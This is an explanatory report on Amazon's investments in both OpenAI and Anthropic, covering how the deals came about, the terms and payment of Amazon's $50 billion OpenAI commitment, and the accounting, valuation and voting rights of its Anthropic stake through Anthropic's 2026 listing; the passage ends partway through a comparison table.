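# Amazon's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic

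## How Amazon came to invest in two rival AI companies

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amazon was already one of the main investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. It had put $8 billion into Anthropic since 2023. Amazon announced the same day that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $100 billion of computing over eight years from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). After these deals, Amazon was an investor in both companies and a supplier to both, and it was also developing its own AI models.

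### What the labs need and what Amazon sells

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. To train a model, a lab runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model as it goes. The lab also needs chips to run the finished model and answer users' questions. These chips need data centres with enough electricity and cooling, and the lab has to pay for much of this before customers pay the lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, at "more than $100 million" (Colvin and Robison, 2023, *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important*). The scale has since grown a great deal, and by October 2025 Anthropic was training its next Claude model on a cluster of 500,000 Amazon chips, according to CRN's *Amazon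 Q3 Results* (2025).

Very few companies own data centres on that scale. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out computing power and storage, so customers pay for what they use and don't have to build their own. The industry measures this capacity by the electric power it draws, in gigawatts. A large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt, according to GeekWire. Amazon added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the year to autumn 2025 and expected to make about $125 billion in capital investments in 2025, mostly in AWS.

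Bedrock, one of two AWS products that matter throughout this subject, is a service through which businesses use AI models from many developers. A bank that keeps its records on AWS can use Bedrock to build a customer-service tool with Claude, and later try another developer's model, without moving its data to a different cloud. Bedrock's value to Amazon depends heavily on which models Amazon can offer there.

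The other product is Trainium, Amazon's AI chip and its alternative to the Nvidia chips that most AI companies use. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October 2025 that the current version delivered up to 40 percent more performance for the price than other options. This is Amazon's own figure, and CRN reported that Trainium had only a small number of very large customers at the time.

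### How Amazon lost OpenAI and backed Anthropic

Amazon was OpenAI's cloud supplier before Microsoft was. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with AWS among its listed donors (OpenAI, 2015). According to documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which GeekWire examined, OpenAI ran its research on AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. As that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Altman told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that Amazon had been difficult about contract terms, especially marketing commitments, and that its "offering wasn't that good technically anyway". Musk's side selected these exhibits to support its case, so they are a partial record, although the figures for the AWS deal come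 from an internal Microsoft presentation.

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In January 2023 OpenAI described Microsoft's Azure as the exclusive cloud provider for all of its research, its products and its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. AWS therefore could not host OpenAI's work or sell access to its models.

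Amazon and OpenAI signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement that took effect on 23 May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. A clause near the end of Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that set out most of its later investment in OpenAI, refers to the agreement. Companies usually sign such agreements before they exchange confidential information, but the subject of these talks is not public and may have had nothing to do with an investment. GeekWire suggested that Microsoft's contractual rights were probably one reason Amazon and OpenAI did not strike a deal sooner. That seems likely, given how much those rights covered in 2023.

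Amazon had good reason to look for a partner that year. AWS was still the largest cloud provider, with 31 to 33 percent of the market, compared with 23 percent for Microsoft and 10 percent for Google. But ChatGPT's success had made AI models a selling point for cloud services, and much of the press described AWS as trying to catch up. Colvin and Robison traced this view to AWS's failure to build or obtain access to a model that matched GPT-4's range or effectiveness. Adam Selipsky, who then ran AWS, did not quite deny that it was behind, but compared the contest to a 10-kilometre race in which the runners had taken about three steps.

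On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Amazon paid $1.25 billion at once, and either company could trigger the remaining $2.75 billion, according to *Amazon steps up AI race with up to $4-B deal*. Amazon took a minority stake without a board seat. Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider and agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips. Amazon said at the time that Anthropic had also made a long-term commitment to offer those models through Bedrock.

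Anthropic's explanation was largely about computing. In *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, the company said that training a leading model requires extensive resources, and presented Amazon's money and chips as the means to keep going. The chips were also a large part of the appeal for Amazon. Brad Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Colvin and Robison that AWS would win if it could offer businesses Anthropic's models at a third of the cost of hosting OpenAI's, though no such price existed yet.

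Amazon finished paying the first $4 billion in 2024 and promised another $4 billion that November, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Invests an Additional $4B in AI Firm Anthropic* (2024) reported, bringing the total to $8 billion. Amazon remained a minority investor. AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic said its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, the part of AWS that designs the Trainium chip, and writing low-level code to improve the chip's performance. This gave Amazon a demanding customer whose work could improve Trainium for other customers.

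Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was close but never exclusive, as Google had also invested in Anthropic. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, studied both partnerships alongside Microsoft's with OpenAI and counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three by January 2025. They also noted that all three cloud companies were developing their own AI models, so investors and labs were already competing to some extent well before Amazon invested in OpenAI.

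### How Microsoft's exclusive rights loosened

Microsoft gradually gave up control over where OpenAI bought computing capacity. In January 2025, the two companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could buy new capacity from another supplier, but only after Microsoft had the chance to provide it. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure.

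Later that year, a few OpenAI models became available on Bedrock. These were open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so Microsoft's exclusive rights did not prevent Amazon from offering them. By November, they had thousands of customers on Bedrock, according to OpenAI. Bedrock still did not offer OpenAI's main commercial models, which power ChatGPT.

The larger change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional company and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI (2025) published the main points:

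- Microsoft lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing.
- OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies. If such a product was an API, it had to run on Azure; other products could run on any cloud.
- OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. OpenAI (2025) said it would start using AWS immediately, with the aim of having all the capacity in place before the end of 2026. The contract centred on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which would run ChatGPT and train new models, so OpenAI had become a large AWS customer without yet adopting Trainium. Amazon made no investment in OpenAI as part of the deal. The contract was less than a sixth of the size of the new Azure commitment, so Microsoft remained by far the more important supplier.

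### What each company lacked at the start of 2026

Amazon had data centres, a chip business and a great deal of cash, but no leading AI model of its own. Customers and Amazon's own developers could use its Nova models, but other companies made the strongest ones. Amazon could sell Claude through Bedrock but not OpenAI's main models. Among the large cloud providers, only Microsoft offered those. Amazon's Trainium chip business also depended heavily on Anthropic. Jassy said other customers were interested in large clusters, but Amazon had built its biggest one specifically for Anthropic.

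OpenAI needed money and computing capacity. Its revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire, but its commitments had grown much faster. AFP's *OpenAI signs $38 bn infrastructure deal with cloud giant AWS* (2025) listed the AWS contract alongside agreements with Oracle, Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia, and the version on LexisNexis gave estimates of about $1 trillion for OpenAI's infrastructure deals in 2025. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $100 billion a year, or roughly five times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The real schedules vary by contract, but OpenAI could not pay such sums from its 2025 level of revenue on any plausible schedule. It needed very fast growth or very large investors, and probably both.

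OpenAI also wanted to reach more business customers. In April 2026 its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to staff that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many of them was Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The memo came after the Amazon deal and promoted it, so Dresser had a reason to make the earlier arrangement look restrictive, but the terms of the Microsoft contract show that the restriction was real.

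### The agreement of 27 February 2026

The February deal addressed most of these needs. Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round, in which the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at the end of March and the other $35 billion later if certain conditions were met, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, becoming the second major lab to adopt the chip. The companies also planned customised OpenAI models for use alongside Nova in Amazon's consumer products. Jassy said in a television interview that he and Altman had been talking "for a while", and that Amazon had already counted on the partnership when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026.

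Microsoft's remaining rights limited what Amazon could sell. Under the October agreement, any API that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure. Amazon and OpenAI therefore announced a more elaborate product, the Stateful Runtime Environment, to be sold through Bedrock. Whereas a "stateless" API keeps no record of a request after answering it, a "stateful" system keeps context and earlier work, so an AI agent can continue a long task across several pieces of software. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of such agents, though Frontier would continue to run on Azure.

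In a joint statement with OpenAI on the same day, Microsoft said it was still the exclusive cloud provider for stateless access to OpenAI's models, including any that came out of the work with Amazon. So Amazon could not simply add OpenAI's main models to Bedrock alongside Claude, even after promising $50 billion. The Information reported that Microsoft later disputed whether its contract with OpenAI allowed the Amazon arrangement at all. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April.

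Amazon's executives explain the two investments by saying that customers will use several models. Outside analysts say the investments protect Amazon if one lab falls behind, help it sell its Trainium chips, and give it access to a market that Microsoft had controlled. People still disagree about whether Amazon can treat two rivals fairly, whether it is financing its own cloud sales, and whether a few cloud companies now control the funding of frontier AI.

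## The terms and payment of the OpenAI investment

Amazon agreed to pay its $50 billion under two contracts. The first $15 billion was due on 31 March 2026, as part of a share purchase that covered the whole funding round. A separate equity commitment letter covered the other $35 billion. Amazon filed the letter with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after removing several passages. The buyer was an Amazon subsidiary, but Amazon guaranteed its obligations under the letter, so OpenAI could claim the money from Amazon if the subsidiary did not pay.

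### The price of the shares

Amazon was buying Series C preferred stock. Preferred shares carry rights that rank ahead of those of common shares, for example a prior claim on the proceeds if the company is sold. The first payment bought 21,812,252 shares. The second was to buy another 50,895,254 for $34,999,999,447.98, an odd figure that arises because $35 billion does not divide evenly by the share price. The price was the same both times:

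- $15,000,000,000 ÷ 21,812,252 = about $687.69 a share
- $34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 = about $687.69 a share

Amazon therefore knew in February that it would pay $687.69 each for the later shares, even if OpenAI's value doubled in the meantime. If the value fell, Amazon could wait, but certain events would still oblige it to buy at that price.

Amazon had some protection against a fall in OpenAI's share price. Preferred shares convert into common shares at a set rate, and a company often promises early investors a better rate if it later sells new shares at a lower price. Under the letter, any such improvement for Series C holders also applied to the shares Amazon had not yet bought.

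### Three routes to the second payment

Amazon could make the second payment by choice, and two events could force it to pay.

| Route | How much Amazon would buy | When Amazon would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon chooses to buy | Any part of the remaining shares, or all of them | Six business days after telling OpenAI |
| A "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs | All the remaining shares | Five business days after OpenAI gives notice |
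| OpenAI prepares to list on a US stock market | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after OpenAI gives notice, or five business days after it publishes its registration statement, whichever is later |

The passages Amazon removed include the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, Amazon described this route only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones".

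A listing would normally have triggered the payment before OpenAI's shares began trading. A company listing in the United States can file its registration statement, Form S-1, confidentially and publish it later. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before the expected listing. If a missing regulatory approval or another problem delayed the payment until after the listing, Amazon would receive publicly traded common stock instead of preferred stock, at the same effective price.

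Amazon did not have to buy if regulators had not approved the purchase, if OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings, or if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself to another company. Amazon could waive these conditions. If OpenAI was being sold, Amazon could still buy its remaining shares up to two business days before the sale closed, and so profit if the acquirer was paying more than $687.69 a share.

### How the commitment could end, and the limit on damages

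If Amazon had not bought all the shares by 31 December 2028, it would no longer have to buy the rest, and OpenAI would no longer have to sell them.

The commitment could also end early if either company validly terminated their Joint Collaboration Agreement, the commercial contract signed the same day under which OpenAI's models reach AWS customers and Amazon's own products. Termination would have cancelled any part of the $35 billion Amazon had not yet paid, but the letter does not provide for Amazon to return shares it had already bought. As GeekWire pointed out, the collaboration agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would have allowed either company to end it.

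The early-termination clause does not mention the contract under which OpenAI buys computing from AWS. But two of the removed conditions appear under the heading "Commercial Agreements", so Amazon's duty to pay may also have depended on that contract, though the published text does not show whether it did.

If either company broke the letter agreement, the other could ask a court to order it to complete the purchase. The letter capped any monetary payment at the amount Amazon had not yet invested, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. After Amazon had paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion, for example, the cap would have been $21.3 billion. The cap did not apply to claims under the cloud contract or the collaboration agreement.

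### What Amazon removed from the letter

SEC rules let companies withhold details that are not material and that they treat as confidential. Apart from email addresses, Amazon removed:

- the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, and some further words about the payment it would trigger;
- the definitions of a "Specified Event" and of how such an event ends, along with the condition for payment that relied on them;
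- the two conditions about commercial agreements;
- the definition of a "Material Breach";
- the list of regulatory approvals that the purchase needed.

The published text does not identify what a Specified Event was, but it does include some of the terms that applied to one. OpenAI had to report a Specified Event within two business days of its senior management learning of it, and Amazon's payment could be put off until the event was over. If the event began before a listing and was still going on a year afterwards, the whole commitment lapsed. It was evidently a problem that both companies could foresee and that might be temporary.

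Press coverage focused mostly on the Mandatory Funding Event. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, The Information reported in February that the conditions for the $35 billion could include OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match or exceed human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. In *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), the financial data company Calcbench cited the Financial Times for the AGI condition and remarked that AGI "seems ripe for interpretation".

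On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This does not rule out the payment described in reports about the Amazon deal, which would fall due at AGI, because Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, and GeekWire took his remark as a sign that the Amazon deal did not.

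Such a milestone would have needed a precise test, because Amazon had only five business days to pay once OpenAI gave notice. If the letter included AGI, the two companies had presumably agreed on a definition that was easier to check than the usual ones.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy and build

The cloud contract added $100 billion over eight years, twice the size of the investment, to the seven-year, $38 billion contract of November 2025, for a total of $138 billion. If the spending is spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $18 billion a year while they overlap.

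Actual spending will probably start lower and rise. Amazon told investors with its first-quarter results that OpenAI's use of the two gigawatts of Trainium capacity would begin to ramp up in 2027. OpenAI is to use Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, and Amazon expects to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027. Neither company has said how much of the $100 billion is for Trainium rather than other services. They have not published the cloud contract, so its minimum payments and cancellation terms are unknown.

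The companies also agreed to build and sell products together. Their joint announcement described the Stateful Runtime Environment, a planned system for long-running AI agents that would give OpenAI's models access to computing power, memory and identity (the credentials that determine which systems an agent may use). It would work with Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's set of tools for running agents, and the companies expected to launch the environment within a few months.

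AWS had the exclusive right among cloud companies to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, but businesses could still buy it directly from OpenAI. Frontier stayed on Azure, so Amazon could sell it but would not host it. According to GeekWire, Microsoft was also entitled at the time to a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers. Some of what OpenAI earned through AWS would therefore go to Microsoft, Amazon's largest cloud competitor.

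The announcement did not name the Amazon consumer products that would use OpenAI's customised models. OpenAI (2026) published the same terms on its own site, and neither version gave a price for the models.

### How Amazon paid

Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had paid the full $50 billion. PYMNTS and 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news report, give the same breakdown from Amazon's quarterly filing. The share numbers below are calculated from the share price of $687.69, and the percentages from OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion.

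| Period | Payment | Shares bought | Total paid | Total as a share of $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion | 1.8% |
| April to June 2026 | $13.7 billion | about 19.9 million | $28.7 billion | 3.4% |
| After 30 June 2026 | $21.3 billion | about 31.0 million | $50.0 billion | 5.9% |

Amazon finished paying more than two years before the deadline, and before OpenAI's use of Trainium was due to ramp up. Accounts differ on why. In *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, an article in his e-commerce newsletter, Drecksler (2026) wrote that Amazon had not disclosed which milestones released the money, which assumes that OpenAI had met some. But the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had neither gone public nor achieved the major technical breakthrough that was the other condition, according to a Chinese summary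 by 张, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

Amazon gave no reason in its filing, as The Information noted at the time. But based on the terms of the letter, the Financial Times' account is much more likely than the alternative.

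A listing cannot have triggered the payment. Under that condition, Amazon had to pay only after OpenAI had published its registration statement, and at the start of August OpenAI was still expected to begin the listing process in 2027, according to 新浪网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

A Mandatory Funding Event is also unlikely, because it would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, and Amazon bought some in the spring and the rest in the summer. The only exception was if the law initially allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, for instance because an approval was outstanding. None of the reports mentions such an obstacle. The simplest explanation is that Amazon used its right to buy whenever it wanted, and that no milestone was involved.

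Amazon gave up the chance to wait when it paid early. Its price was fixed, and it could have kept its $35 billion while it watched how OpenAI developed. If OpenAI had met no milestone and had not moved towards a listing by the end of 2028, Amazon would have owed nothing more. Amazon instead took on the full risk of the investment in 2026 and gave OpenAI cash that OpenAI could not yet demand.

### The size of the stake and its voting rights

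The Financial Times put Amazon's stake at about 5 percent, and Amazon declined to comment on the figure. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the round, and the reported $852 billion appears to be its post-money valuation, which includes the money raised. Amazon's $50 billion is 5.9 percent of that, somewhat more than the newspaper's figure.

The share count gives the same result. At $687.69 a share, a valuation of $852 billion implies about 1.24 billion OpenAI shares, and Amazon bought 72.7 million of them, or about 5.9 percent. For the stake to be exactly 5 percent, OpenAI would need about 1.45 billion shares. The newspaper may have rounded loosely, or OpenAI may have issued more shares since the round, for example to employees. The difference between the two percentages is worth about $7 billion at the reported valuation. Without a current share count from OpenAI, it is safest to describe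 the stake as between 5 and 6 percent.

It is less clear whether Amazon can vote its shares. The letter mentions two kinds of stock, Series C and Series C-NV, but does not define "NV", which probably stands for "non-voting". (The "NV" in the name of Amazon's subsidiary probably refers to Nevada, where it is registered.) Amazon bought Series C shares, and the existence of a separate NV class suggests that Series C shares carry votes.

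Amazon's accounts also suggest, indirectly, that its OpenAI shares carry voting rights. In the passages of its first-quarter report that Calcbench quoted, Amazon called its Anthropic shares "nonvoting preferred stock" but described its OpenAI shares only as "Series C Preferred Stock". OpenAI's certificate of designation defines the rights of each class, but Amazon did not include it among the exhibits to its February filing. Even with full voting rights, a holder of 5 or 6 percent could not control OpenAI by itself.

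Amazon may have to wait some time before it can sell its OpenAI shares. According to 钛媒体, Amazon's preferred shares will convert into common stock if OpenAI lists, and Amazon expects a customary lock-up, during which existing investors may not sell. OpenAI had not listed when Amazon made its last payment. In May, Calcbench wrote that a listing was supposedly due later in 2026, but by August it was expected in 2027. OpenAI could file confidentially before then.

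## The terms and value of the Anthropic investment

Amazon built its Anthropic stake over almost three years, starting with loans that could convert into shares. By August 2026 it had paid $18 billion, much less than the $50 billion it paid OpenAI, but its Anthropic stake is worth far more than its OpenAI stake. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq that November, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued Amazon's shares at about $161 billion at the offer price.

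### The first $8 billion

According to Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), the $8 billion that the company invested in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 bought convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Amazon paid in instalments, including $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and a planned $1.4 billion in the fourth, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of an Amazon filing.

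Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. These low prices explain most of the later profit. At $2.09, $1 billion of notes becomes about 478 million shares, which are worth almost $40 billion at $83, the price in Anthropic's listing.

Amazon converted some of the notes into nonvoting preferred stock in early 2025 and more in early 2026, but kept most of them. At the end of March 2026, it valued the remaining notes at $42.2 billion, including $36.3 billion of unrealised gain, which implies that they cost about $5.9 billion of the original $8 billion.

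### The April 2026 agreement

On 20 April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, this time directly in preferred stock, and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available. The companies priced the $5 billion investment at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

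Amazon appears to have paid the same price in late April as the investors in Anthropic's February funding round, the Series G. They put in $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, or $380 billion after it. Bloomberg inferred that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors, but Amazon's advantage was that it could still buy at the February price.

The $20 billion is a facility that Anthropic can draw on when it chooses, up to the amount Amazon has made available. That amount started at zero and increases as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity to Anthropic, so it depends on how quickly Amazon builds. Anthropic does not have to reach a revenue or research target. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the financing contract with its listing documents but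 blacked out the capacity figures. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much Anthropic can draw at any given time.

Anthropic would now issue Amazon common stock in return for any money it drew, whereas before the listing it would have issued new convertible notes. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

Anthropic may not need the money soon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. It also puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the company could still want the facility later.

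### Why some sources say $13 billion and others $18 billion

The April agreement also gave Amazon an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds, with any amount invested deducted from the $20 billion facility. Amazon used the whole option in the Series H round in May, leaving $15 billion in the facility, according to the second-quarter filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

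| Date | What Amazon bought | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | Series G nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Not yet drawn | New notes or common stock | up to $15 billion | up to $33 billion |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic stood at $18 billion in August. Sources that give $13 billion leave out the May investment. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in early June that Amazon had added $5 billion to its original $8 billion and could invest up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds up the three investments in Amazon's second-quarter filing to get $18 billion as of 30 June. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred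 stock* (2026) gives $10 billion for the second quarter alone, which brings the original $8 billion to the same total. The maximum is $33 billion on either count, because the May investment came out of the $20 billion.

### What Anthropic agreed to buy

Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of about $11 billion a year. It owes this minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg. The $110 billion is about a seventh of the total computing commitments that Mowshowitz counted.

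Amazon says Anthropic also secured up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. AWS remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, according to the Series H announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean investment fund.

Anthropic's $110 billion minimum may not pay for the maximum of five gigawatts. For a rough comparison, OpenAI's newer AWS contract is worth $100 billion over eight years for about two gigawatts of Trainium, or about $6 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost about $300 billion over ten years. Trainium probably costs less than that, because OpenAI's contract also covers other services, but Anthropic would probably still have to spend well above its minimum to use all five gigawatts.

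Amazon's contract with Anthropic, like its contract with OpenAI, includes terms about how well AWS chips must perform. Amazon has not disclosed what happens if the chips fall short.

### How Amazon values the notes and the shares

Amazon holds both notes and preferred stock in Anthropic, and accounts for them differently. It re-estimates the value of the notes every quarter. The notes aren't traded, so Amazon bases its estimate on their terms, recent sales of Anthropic's shares and the expected timing of events such as a listing, then applies a discount because the notes are hard to sell. Amazon records any gain in a separate part of shareholders' equity, not in net income.

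Amazon changes the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock only when it can observe a new price, usually from a funding round, or when the stock has lost value. Amazon includes these changes in net income as non-operating gains or losses.

| | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $45.8 billion | $42.2 billion |
| Nonvoting preferred stock | $14.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
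| Total | $60.6 billion | $74.2 billion |

The value of the notes fell in the first quarter because Amazon converted some of them to preferred stock. The value of the preferred stock rose by $17.2 billion, of which $12.3 billion came from an increase in the share price and $4.9 billion from the converted notes.

The conversion also moved $4.5 billion of gains that Amazon had already built up on the converted notes into net income. This did not make Amazon richer, since it had only exchanged one claim on Anthropic for another. Together, the reclassified gains and the price increase added $16.8 billion to Amazon's first-quarter pre-tax income, more than two-fifths of the $39.8 billion total.

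Amazon's OpenAI shares had no comparable effect. At the end of March, Amazon held $48.1 billion of stock in private companies under the same accounting method, including the $32.0 billion of Anthropic stock. The remaining $16.1 billion included the first OpenAI shares it bought, for which it paid $15 billion, so Amazon was evidently still carrying them at about that price.

### The second-quarter gain

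The $74.2 billion reflected Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. On 28 May Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. Amazon then raised the recorded value of its preferred stock by $50.5 billion. The change in valuation accounts for almost all of this:

- $900 billion ÷ $380 billion = 2.368, so the share price rose by about 137 percent.
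- Amazon held $32 billion of preferred stock at the end of March and bought $5 billion more in April at the February price.
- $37 billion × 1.368 = about $50.6 billion.

The calculation is approximate because it ignores other shares that Anthropic issued between the two rounds.

Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter of 2026, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". Its operating income, the profit from its own businesses, was $27.5 billion. Thrift (2026), in *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings*, advised investors to consider the two figures separately because the gain was not recurring revenue from the cloud or retail businesses. Amazon also recorded $15.9 billion of tax expense in the first half of the year, mainly because its Anthropic stock had risen in value.

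The notes probably gained even more, without any effect on net income. Amazon reports its stakes in both labs on its balance sheet under "other assets", which grew from $151.8 billion to $284.1 billion during the quarter. The gain on the preferred stock and Amazon's new payments to the two labs explain a little over half of that growth, which leaves about $58 billion. The notes would have gained about that much if their $42.2 billion value also rose by 137 percent. This estimate suggests that they were worth about $100 billion by the end of June.

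The same increase produced a loss in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and attributed $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The notes are debts that cost Anthropic more to settle as its share price rises.

### Why there was no comparable gain in the third quarter

Amazon gained $62.9 billion from its stakes in private companies between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The first two quarters account for $62.8 billion of that, so the third quarter added only about $0.1 billion. For the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) reported a gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic.

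The difference was mostly due to timing. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, which gave Amazon a new price for valuing its stake. The Series H round in May 2026 appears to have been the last before the listing in November, so Amazon had no new price to record between July and September, however well Anthropic's business was doing.

The fourth quarter will probably bring another large gain, because Anthropic's shares now trade well above the Series H price. Amazon may also have to revalue its shares every quarter from now on, whether or not Anthropic raises money. Liverance (2026) calculates in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* that every $1 change in Anthropic's share price adds or removes about $1.9 billion. In 2022, a fall in the value of Amazon's stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, contributed to a net loss for the year,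 although Amazon's businesses made an operating profit.

### The listing and the size of the stake

Anthropic priced its listing on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and trading began the next day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. At that price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $188 billion. Amazon has said it is keeping them.

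Anthropic's final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent. Some reports, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), give 14.7 percent, the figure in an earlier draft. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent. That figure is hypothetical, because Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is no more than 12 percent. Amazon could have waived the limit for the listing but chose not to.

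Amazon's 14.6 percent stake appears to exceed the 12 percent limit. The most likely explanation is that the limit uses a broader count of shares, including those that Anthropic may still have to issue to employees and noteholders. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of about 13.3 billion. But Fortune valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18.1 billion shares. Amazon owns 10.7 percent of that larger total, which is under the limit.

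### What the shares do not give Amazon

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, except where the law requires them. They are Class N shares, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. If Amazon sells a Class N share to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share and the buyer can vote with it.

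Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters through a single Class F share owned by a company they set up. The share gives them no claim on Anthropic's profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. It is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders' majority applies to electing the other directors. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

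Amazon has no vote in these decisions. Even if its shares carried votes, the founders could outvote Amazon and every other stockholder combined on general matters. Amazon's influence over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from its commercial role as Anthropic's primary cloud provider and a seller of Claude through Bedrock.

### The two holdings compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more available | $50 billion, the full commitment |
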